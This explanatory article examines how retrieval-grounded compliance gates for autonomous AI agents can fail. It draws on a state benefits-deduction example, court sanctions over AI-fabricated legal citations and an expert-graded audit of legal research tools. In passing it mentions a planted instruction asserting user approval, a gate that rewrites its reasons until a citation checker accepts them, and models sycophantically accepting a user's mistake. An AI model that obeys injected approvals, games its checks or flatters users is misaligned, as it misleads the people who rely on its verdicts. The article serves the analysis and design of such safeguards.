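# How reliable are retrieval-grounded compliance checks for autonomous agents?

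## How a retrieval-grounded compliance check works and where it can fail

A compliance check for an AI agent takes an action the agent proposes and returns a verdict on whether the applicable rules allow it. Many such checks could use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches a collection of documents, such as statutes or company policies, and a language model then answers from the results. A check is a gate when its verdict decides whether the action runs, stops or goes to a person.

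*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, defines them as software in which a large language model keeps state between interactions, plans several steps towards a user's goal, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include drones and self-driving vehicles, but still requires that an agent can act without approval for each step.

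Someone is still responsible for the result. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite Robodebt, the Australian scheme of automated welfare debts, as a case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. A valid login doesn't help much either because, as Blycha and colleagues observe, current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted.

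One response is to build agents that refuse illegal actions themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that agents should do this even when the actions serve the people they work for. With a gate, a second system does the refusing. It has to check each action separately because, as *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues, a firm in a regulated field can certify only that a particular recommendation on a particular account satisfied the rule, not that its agent is broadly suitable.

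Compliance checks differ in when they work out what the rules require. Among the systems that *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists, ShieldAgent derives checkable rules from policy documents, while PolicyGuard uses a model to judge whether the agent is following the policy. A retrieval-grounded gate looks up the relevant rule for each action. This suits laws that vary by place and date, but each lookup can introduce an error.

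### One deduction in four states

Suppose a state unemployment office runs an agent that prepares weekly payments. A claimant is due $300. A file from the food-stamp agency shows that she once received $600 too much in food stamps. The agent proposes to withhold $60 from this week's payment and send it to that agency.

Federal law leaves the answer largely to the states. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 37-86* (1986), federal requirements barred states from taking unemployment benefits to pay debts, except for child support and earlier overpayments of those benefits. Congress had just added an exception for food-stamp debts, which each state could choose whether to use.

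State laws differ, so the same $60 deduction can be optional in Arizona, compulsory in Massachusetts and unlawful in Alaska. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Recovery of uncollected overissuance of food stamp coupons*, the department "may deduct and withhold" such a debt, on conditions. The Massachusetts Legislature used "shall" instead. Montana's statute also uses "shall", but with an exception discussed below. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested legal research tools on this question, reports that Alaska has no statute authorising the deduction.

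### From proposal to verdict

The check starts with the action the agent proposes, typically a call to a software tool, such as one to withhold $60 from the claimant's payment for the food-stamp agency. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates in advance. A gate takes the tool, its arguments and a store of facts, and either allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it names the rule so that the agent can try another plan. The wording of the call can affect which law the check looks for. If the tool is instead called "set payment amount" and the agent enters $240, nothing in the call shows that a debt is being collected, so the check may search for the wrong law.

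Next the system describes the facts. The state and the kind of debt are easy to establish, but the amount to withhold is harder. The U.S. Department of Labor explained in 1986 that the claimant's admission that she owes the money is not enough, and that the amount must come from her own written figure, an agreement with the food-stamp agency or a court order. A consent clause in the application form does not count as such an agreement, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 37-96, Change 2* (1999). A database field that reads "consent: yes" could therefore be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision at the gate. Child support comes out of the payment first, and if less than $60 remains, the office may take only what remains.

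*NOMOS* guards against one source of wrong facts, the agent's own claims. Its store accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so a planted instruction asserting that "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect. This rule does not help with missing facts. If nobody entered the agreement in the office's database, even an honest agent cannot report it.

The system forms a query from the action and the facts. The query can omit the state or the date, or ask too broadly about "government debts" in general. It can also use different words from the statute. The food-stamp programme is now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but Arizona's statute still refers to "food stamp coupons", so a keyword search for "SNAP" would miss it. Some products also limit the length of a question, and Afane and colleagues had to cut the definitions from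 some of their questions to fit.

The next stage is retrieval, the first of RAG's two basic steps. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare RAG to an open-book exam, because the model can consult the relevant text and doesn't have to rely on what it retained from training. They argue that similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, since a passage can closely match the query but come from another state or decade, or apply only to a special case.

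The federal statute behind the example, as given in the Social Security Administration's *Provisions of State Laws*, provides in one paragraph that a state agency "may deduct and withhold" food-stamp debts and in another that it "shall deduct and withhold" child support. The two paragraphs then list nearly the same three ways of setting the amount, so a search by text similarity could easily return the second for a question about the first.

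The gate needs the governing rule, meaning the provision and its exceptions that determine whether the action is allowed at that place and time. In Montana, that rule is spread across three pieces of text. FindLaw, a legal website, reproduces the unemployment statute as of January 2024. Subsection (3) orders the deduction "except as provided in subsection (7)", and subsection (7) forbids it in cases that meet a section in a different title of the code. That section, the Montana Legislature's *Overpayment of assistance*, protects a recipient whose overpayment arose from the agency's own error, if she reported the possible error and the agency either denied it or failed to respond within 30 days. The protection does not apply in cases of fraud. A system that cuts statutes into short passages may retrieve subsection (3) but miss both subsection (7) and the section it refers to. Even if the system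 retrieves all three, the verdict depends on whether the recipient reported the error and how the agency responded, which the unemployment office may have no record of.

Then a model applies the passages to the facts. In simplified form, the deduction is lawful only if

A and B and C and not E,

where A is a state statute that authorises it, B an amount set in one of the three accepted ways, C an arrangement for the food-stamp agency to reimburse the administrative costs (both Arizona and Montana require one), and E an exception that covers the case. The model can have the right passage and misread it. The federal statute also obliges unemployment offices to share wage records with food-stamp agencies, for instance, and a model might take that duty to share information for a power to take money. It might also apply a provision that has lapsed but remains printed in the code. Or it might supply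 a source of its own that exists nowhere.

Finally, the gate acts on the verdict. It can allow the deduction, block it, or escalate an undecided case to a person. If it allows a deduction the rules forbid (a false permission), the claimant loses money she is legally entitled to. A false block stops a deduction the rules allow. In Massachusetts, where the deduction is compulsory once the conditions hold, a false block leaves the office in breach of its own statute, even though people tend to think of blocking as the safe error.

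A gate can easily mishandle uncertainty. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), which concerns Canadian and Quebec law, describes a model that scores a text between 0 and 1 and a program that starts corrections at 0.80 or below. If the model's reply indicates that it has too little information, or the program cannot parse the reply, the program stores no score. A gate built the same way would need an explicit instruction for the missing score, because code that reacts only to low scores would allow the action.

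Escalation works only if the system can recognise which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* argues that language models cannot make this distinction. For example, checking whether $60 exceeds the remaining payment takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether the claimant made a "fully informed decision" to repay takes judgment. The quoted phrase comes from the policy that the U.S. Department of Labor circulated in 1999.

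### Fabrication, misgrounding and omission

A compliance check can make three kinds of errors about sources. Fabrication is citing or quoting a source, passage or authorisation that does not exist. Misgrounding is citing a real source that does not support the claim or does not apply to the case. Omission is leaving out a relevant rule, exception or condition.

None of the three leads to a fixed outcome. Each can produce either kind of wrong verdict, and each can sit behind a verdict that happens to be right:

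| | False permission | False block | Right verdict, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Alaska: the model cites an invented section that authorises the deduction. | Arizona, all conditions met: the model quotes an invented minimum income below which nobody may deduct. | Alaska: the model blocks, but quotes an invented ban. |
| Misgrounding | Alaska: the model relies on the state's child-support statute. | Massachusetts, all conditions met: the model applies Montana's exception. | Arizona, all conditions met: the model allows the deduction, but cites the child-support paragraph of the federal statute. |
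| Omission | Montana: the model leaves out the exception, and this claimant had reported the agency's error and heard nothing. | Arizona, all conditions met: the search misses the statute, and the model finds no authority. | Montana, all conditions met: the model leaves out the exception, and this claimant happens to fall outside it. |

In tests by Afane and colleagues, one commercial tool misgrounded its answer for Alaska, answering yes and citing the child-support statute among others. Magesh and colleagues regard such errors as potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. A program can check whether a citation exists, but someone has to read the source, judge whether it applies and compare it with the claim to find out whether it supports the verdict.

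Omission can push the gate towards either blocking or allowing an action, depending on which part of the rule is missing. If the gate doesn't retrieve the authorising statute (A), it will tend to block. If it doesn't retrieve the exception (E), it can't test the case against that exception and will tend to allow. In the second case, the citations may all be real and accurate, so a reviewer could check every one without finding the error.

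The correct verdicts in the last column matter for testing because a gate that ignores Montana's exception will score well on a test set of ordinary claimants but fail on claimants the exception protects.

### "No prohibition found" and "permitted"

A gate could check whether any rule forbids the action, and allow it if the search finds none. This method has two flaws when used generally.

The search may simply have missed the prohibition. An empty result is only as reliable as the search and the collection it covered. For example, a search limited to statutes will not find a ban that is in a regulation.

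The other objection would apply even if the search were perfect. Some actions are forbidden unless a rule authorises them, and deducting a food-stamp debt from unemployment benefits is one of them. The federal statute, as published by the Social Security Administration, requires states to spend money from the unemployment fund on unemployment compensation, apart from a list of exceptions. The U.S. Department of Labor told state offices that they could withhold a food-stamp debt only "if State law so provides", and assumed that most states would have to amend their laws first. A search of Alaska's code for a ban on food-stamp deductions could therefore correctly find nothing, and the deduction would still be unlawful. The gate should instead look for a provision that authorises the deduction, and block or escalate if there is none.

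Authorisation may also have to come from a person. Even in Arizona, releasing the $60 requires the claimant's own figure, an agreement or a court order, in addition to the statute. *NOMOS* is similarly strict about a user's confirmation, which covers only the first attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new one.

If the gate required positive authorisation for every action, it would block a good deal of harmless work. For example, there may be no provision that specifically permits the agent to send the claimant an appointment reminder. The operator therefore has to decide, for each type of action, whether the law allows it unless prohibited or prohibits it unless authorised. Finding no prohibition supports a result of "permitted" only if the law allows the action by default and the search was good enough to find a prohibition if one existed.

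### Borrowing evidence from lawyers' tools

Much of the evidence on how often these errors happen comes from tools that answer people's questions. Magesh and colleagues tested products that lawyers use for research, and Afane and colleagues tested tools that compare statutes across states. *Compliance Brain Assistant* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that answers compliance staff's questions, and scores it on expected keywords and on a model's grading of its answers. No tool's answer released or stopped an action in these studies, so applying their results to gates is an inference that needs to be justified.

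The kinds of error that arise with lawyers' questions should carry over to a retrieval-grounded gate, which also has to find and apply legal text, often from the same statutes. Whether Alaska authorises the deduction, for example, is the same question in both settings.

A published hallucination rate may overstate or understate the rate of false permissions, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other, partly because of how researchers score answers. Magesh and colleagues count a correct answer with the wrong source as a hallucination, although a gate might reach the right verdict from it. They count a partly correct answer as correct, although the missing part could be Montana's exception. They count a refusal as incomplete, whereas a gate could escalate the case.

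A lawyer can also read the cited source before relying on it, while a gate's verdict takes effect immediately. The lawyer usually supplies the facts too, whereas a gate has to find them. A research tool's perfect answers about Montana's deduction statute are therefore no evidence that a gate built on it would find the claimant's unanswered letter.

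## What court sanction cases show

Courts sometimes publish orders about lawyers who relied on wrong answers from AI tools, and these orders are the most visible record of legal AI failing in real use. The best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, involved a general chatbot, ChatGPT. The claimant's New York lawyers used it in a personal injury claim against an airline because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose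 name appeared on a fake opinion.

This kind of fabrication is easy to catch by looking up the case, and retrieval should make it rarer. But a model given real documents can still misinterpret them, as happened to a Kentucky lawyer in 2026.

### Real authorities, false law

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris appealed his prison sentence to the Sixth Circuit. He had pleaded guilty, and the trial court had raised his offence level by two under the federal Sentencing Guidelines after finding that he played a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer filed two briefs challenging that increase, known as an enhancement.

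The judges first became suspicious because of a file name. The main brief had arrived as "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is the AI platform of Westlaw, a legal research service. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of a legal research system that uses RAG and still hallucinates. The judges then checked the citations and found three problems:

| Source cited | What the lawyer's brief attributed to it | What the judges found |
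|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | A sentence saying that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | No such sentence |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | A reversed enhancement, with a quotation about people who merely facilitate a crime | No such quotation, and the court had upheld the enhancement |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | An enhancement vacated because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone, with a quotation | No such quotation. The court had vacated the enhancement over how to count participants, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

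The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority, so a mix-up of citations was unlikely. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced all three quotations and that he had misrepresented both decisions. A staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to get a first draft, and the lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

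In the terms used above, the quotations are fabrications and the accounts of the two decisions are misgrounding. A program that checked only whether the cited sources exist would have passed all three. One that searched the sources for the quoted words would have flagged all three quotations, but it would not have detected that *Washington* was decided the other way. For a gate, this error is the most worrying, because a system that mistakes an upheld penalty for a reversed one could also mistake a prohibition for a permission.

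The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, because he had still given it false quotations and misleading arguments. Lawyers must verify what they submit whatever tools they use, and he could not leave the supervision of AI output to staff. The Sixth Circuit added that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal technology providers, citing the audit by Magesh and colleagues.

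The court refused to pay Farris's lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and to its chief judge, who would consider disciplinary proceedings. A new lawyer had to file new briefs, which delayed the decision on Farris's sentence.

The opinion gives no technical cause. CoCounsel may have failed to retrieve *Washington*, or it may have retrieved the decision and misread it. The opinion also does not show how much the six hours of editing added to the misdescriptions. *Farris* therefore establishes that a retrieval-based legal product can contribute to these errors in practice, but not which stage failed.

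Drafting a brief also differs from checking an action because the lawyer wants support for one side. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge John Bush (2026) repeats earlier decisions' observation that AI tools are more likely to hallucinate when little or no authority fits the request, such as when a lawyer wants a citation for an unsupported principle. Nobody measured this in the case, but it is relevant to how a gate phrases its search. For example, a gate might search for "the statute authorising food-stamp deductions" in Alaska, where no such statute exists.

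### A correction that kept the error

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a Delaware dispute over the advancement of legal fees, the defendants pointed out on 27 January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

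One of those statements relied on *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Even after the correction, the lawyer cited it for the idea that fiduciaries' financial stakes almost always align with those of the entities they serve. According to Will, the decision does not contain that idea. The lawyer nevertheless insisted that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

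The first half of that defence was easy to check, but checking the second half required reading *Perconti*. Deleting the quotation marks also made the remaining error harder to detect automatically, because a program that compares quotations with their sources would have had nothing to compare. A gate that rewrites its reasons until such a program accepts them could likewise delete the quotation marks and leave the error in place.

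The lawyer's clients won the fee dispute even though the brief contained false law. Scoring the case by its outcome alone would have missed that error, just as it would miss a compliance gate that can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product, to help draft and condense arguments. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the product. On 13 November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because the firm had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

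### Few orders involve a legal research tool

*Leiske* lies between *Mata* and *Farris*, since Perplexity Enterprise searches for material but is not a specialist legal product. In a similar British case from late 2026, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, access to a search engine did not prevent the AI from inventing a precedent.

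*Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, also involved a specialist service. A declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist, and the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law. It denied sanctions because nobody had acted recklessly or in bad faith. Charlotin lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool but does not identify which feature supplied the citation, so the citation may not have come from a retrieval-based assistant. *Farris* is much firmer evidence because the lawyer explained how he made the draft.

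Most court sanction cases bear less directly on retrieval-grounded compliance checks. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants involved were most often using chatbots.

### Errors that got past reviewers

Several people had reviewed or signed some of these filings. According to Brinsa, a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations in *Leiske*, and the lawyer who signed the brief did not verify them himself. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for the company Lexos each broke the rule on signing court papers by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority.

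Judges were still imposing sanctions in late 2026. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports on a California lawyer who relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations and holdings in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance case. In September, a federal judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs in that case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case from November in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute.

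Court sanction cases show that errors can survive human review, but not how often reviewers catch them, because a firm that finds an invented citation before filing normally deletes it and the court never learns of it. A compliance gate that acts on its own verdict lacks even this imperfect human review.

### What the database contains

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he found little data on hallucinations. He includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out cases in which only an opponent alleged hallucination.

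The number of recorded cases involving hallucinations in legal filings has grown more than tenfold in 16 months. MPR News (2025) reported 206 in July 2025. Charlotin listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and had identified 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

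The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The recent figures are probably incomplete, though. Those four numbers add up to 1,390, so if they go by the date of each decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives Charlotin's count as only 712 in December 2025. That would mean more than 200 older decisions were added later, so the counts for the third and fourth quarters of 2026 should rise too. The decline may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks.

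An early 2026 version of the database has 912 cases. Its 50 latest entries, dated 9 to 23 January, give an idea of what the errors are. They break down as follows, and an entry can fall into several categories.

| Type of error | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated material, nearly always case law | 47 |
| False quotations | 10 |
| Misrepresented material | 17 |
| Overturned case law | 2 |

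All 17 entries that include misrepresentation also include a fabricated source or a false quotation. One explanation is that AI tools rarely misdescribe a source without also inventing something. It seems at least as likely that judges check the rest of a brief after finding an invented case, but have less reason to check a brief with only real cases and no false quotations. *Farris* fits the second explanation, since the judges were following up a suspicious file name and three false quotations when they discovered what *Washington* had decided.

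Self-represented litigants account for 28 of the 50 entries, and lawyers, including one prosecutor, account for the other 22. The mix is similar in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers and their teams, and the rest are mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares describe his collection and do not establish who makes errors more often.

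In the cases that do involve lawyers, most of the firms are small. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre, examined 114 such cases and found that solo practices made up half of the firms involved and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Smaller firms may use cheaper tools or have fewer people to check a draft. They may also file a large share of the cases. The sample is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

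### Why the counts do not give an error rate

To get from a number of cases to an error rate, one would have to know how many AI-assisted filings there were and how many of the faulty ones courts noticed. In simplified form,

C = N × e × d,

where C is the number of recorded cases, N the number of AI-assisted filings, e the share of them with a serious error, and d the share of those errors that ends up in the database. Only C is known. Suppose that C is 400 in a quarter. That would fit 40,000 filings with an error rate of 2% if half of the errors came to light. It would fit 400,000 filings with an error rate of 10% equally well if only 1% did.

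Researchers have begun to estimate N, at least for some courts. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The estimate depends heavily on calibration. On one sample of complaints, changing one threshold moved the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. Even a perfect count of AI-written complaints would not show which tool produced them or how many contained false law.

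If AI use in other courts grew in the same way, a falling C would mean e or d fell. Charlotin's explanation is about e, the errors themselves. But d could have fallen as well if tools now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, because misdescriptions are harder to notice. The quarterly counts are compatible with both explanations.

Detection is also uneven. In *Leiske* the opponents found the errors, while in *Farris* and *Whiting* the judges found them themselves. The *Whiting* judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Bush calls this count conservative because they left out anything that might have been mere sloppiness. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, from January 2026, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which flagged at least two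 hallucinations and several misrepresentations. He offers demonstrations of this software, so he has some interest in such findings, but the case does suggest that courts let errors through. In July 2025 he told NPR, as MPR News reported, that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had listed.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) compares the 719 cases then in the database with all American litigation. They were a tiny fraction of the total, and would probably remain so even if undetected cases were added. But most of that litigation may not have involved AI, so the small fraction is little evidence that any tool is reliable.

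Comparing tools is even harder. Only three of the 50 entries from January 2026 name a tool. Two name ChatGPT, and the third is the unclear Bloomberg Law case. Another 44 list the AI use itself as "implied". In *Whiting*, the judges asked the lawyers whether they had used generative AI, and the lawyers refused to answer, calling the court's order void. A low number of cases involving CoCounsel could therefore mean that it makes few errors, that fewer people use it, or that its users rarely have to explain themselves.

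Court records rarely show the equivalent of a false block, where a tool wrongly tells a lawyer that no authority supports an argument. The lawyer may drop the argument, and neither the judge nor the opponent will learn of the error.

The other is omission. None of the labels on the 50 entries refers to a missing rule or exception, and the closest is the one for overturned case law. An opponent who notices a missing exception will usually raise it in reply, and the judge will treat it as ordinary legal argument. A tool could therefore miss Montana's exception in every case without adding an entry to Charlotin's database.

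## Expert-graded audits of legal research tools

Court records don't show how many answers a tool produced in total, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. An audit can measure one because researchers put a fixed set of questions to a product and people with legal training grade every answer. In the best-known audit, Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024. Both companies have since replaced those products, so the error rates are out of date, but the way the team defined and explained errors is still useful to anyone building a compliance gate.

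LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive asserted that RAG cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence, and "hallucination" had no fixed meaning. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. The LexisNexis claim could be true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate.

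### 202 questions, graded by hand

The team tested three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is a Thomson Reuters product, searched only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4 without any search.

They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the evaluation, so that nobody could later pick the ones that produced the most errors. They reworded a few afterwards, which barely changed the results. The questions fell into four categories:

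| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

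Graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. Graders then checked whether the cited sources supported the correct answers. Correct answers with supporting sources counted as accurate. Answers that were incorrect or cited sources that did not support them counted as hallucinated. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

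To test the grading, a fourth person who had seen only the written instructions regraded a random sample of 48 answers. That person chose the same outcome 85.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. The team reports a kappa of 0.77, which implies a c of about 0.37. Agreement was good for legal work, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between two tools means little.

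### What the tools got wrong

The first three columns below follow from the team's counts. The last is a recalculation that leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 34 of 165 (21%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 66 of 151 (44%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 34 of 74 (46%) |
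| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 87 of 185 (47%) |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both have a headline error rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it rarely answered. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4. These error rates among answered questions are slightly too high, because the excluded "incomplete" responses include some correct answers that lacked a citation. A compliance gate with the same record would refer 63% of its cases to a person and still make errors in nearly half of the rest.

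The 70 questions about a particular place or date are the most like those a compliance gate would face. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 13 of them, Ask Practical Law AI on 18 and Westlaw on 29. Nineteen of the 70 asked for the rule in one federal circuit on a point where circuits disagree. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to only eight of those 19, and seven of the eight answers were hallucinated. On 11 questions where a court had recently changed the law, Lexis+ AI failed three times and Westlaw six. These groups are too small to support precise rates, but they suggest that a tool with access to current law may still fail to apply it.

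### Causes of the errors

All three products listed the documents they had retrieved. The team compared those lists with the answers to work out what had probably gone wrong. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval: the search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
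| Inapplicable authority: the source came from the wrong place, court or statute, or was no longer good law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error: the model misread or misapplied the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

One question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. In this example of naive retrieval, the search matched the words of the question but missed the legal issue. A gate would fail in the same way if it searched for "set payment amount" when the real issue was debt collection.

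One Lexis+ AI answer was a clear case of inapplicable authority. According to the answer, when a driver cannot produce identification, police may search places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. The answer treated *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* In a gate, this would be a false permission backed by a real citation. The same kind of mistake can also lead to a false block. Another Lexis+ AI answer presented a Missouri ban on unauthorised camping on state land as current law, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down.

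Reasoning errors were most common in Westlaw, often after its search had found relevant material. One answer stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's operator. Other answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. In *Doo v. Packwood*, for example, a trial court refused to enforce a covenant against running a grocery store in a building, and the appeal court reversed that ruling. Westlaw gave the trial court's view as the result.

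These differences affect what a developer should fix. Better search might have prevented many of Lexis+ AI's errors, but would have helped less with Westlaw's.

Sycophancy was rarer than one might expect. When the team asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited case law. But Lexis+ AI failed both questions about Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who does not exist. When asked for his notable opinions, it offered a real case by someone else.

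### Bad law without a citation

Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's answers sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. One question was about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing an equity claim also decide related legal issues. The answer gave the correct rule with a source, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording matched a Missouri appeal decision that appeared only in the search results below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same point.

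The team suspects that Westlaw wrote its text first, then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag, Westlaw's warning that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. They could not inspect the software to confirm this. If they are right, the filter removed the citation that would have revealed the error but left the error in the text. A gate should therefore screen out repealed and overruled material before the model reads it, and treat any legal statement without a source as unsupported.

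Screening would still miss some cases. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different decision that described *Casey*, and Lexis's own citation checker gave that decision a positive symbol because no court had overturned it.

### What 17 to 33 percent does and doesn't measure

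Graders had labelled partly correct answers separately, but the team merged them with the correct ones in the final analysis. The published range for the commercial tools therefore probably understates omissions. An omission counts toward that range only when the missing part makes the rest of the answer false, as with the Missouri camping ban.

In another respect, the range probably overstates how often the tools fail in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose difficult questions, such as those involving disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law. They say their rate does not estimate how often the tools fail across all the questions lawyers ask. They wanted to test vendors' claims that RAG had solved hallucination, and a hard test is a fair way to do that.

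Difficulty doesn't explain all the errors. Twenty questions asked for well-established rules, such as the fair use factors. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of these, but Westlaw did on nine. Length may be part of the reason. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports the team's point that Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for false statements, and one false statement was enough for an answer to fail. A compliance gate that needs only a verdict and a short reason would have less room for stray errors, but an error in the deciding sentence would do just as much harm.

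The study's first version drew immediate objections because it compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which has a much narrower collection. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics said the two products were not comparable. The team answered that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first results came out, and the team ran the same questions on the tool in late May 2024. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as either of the other products.

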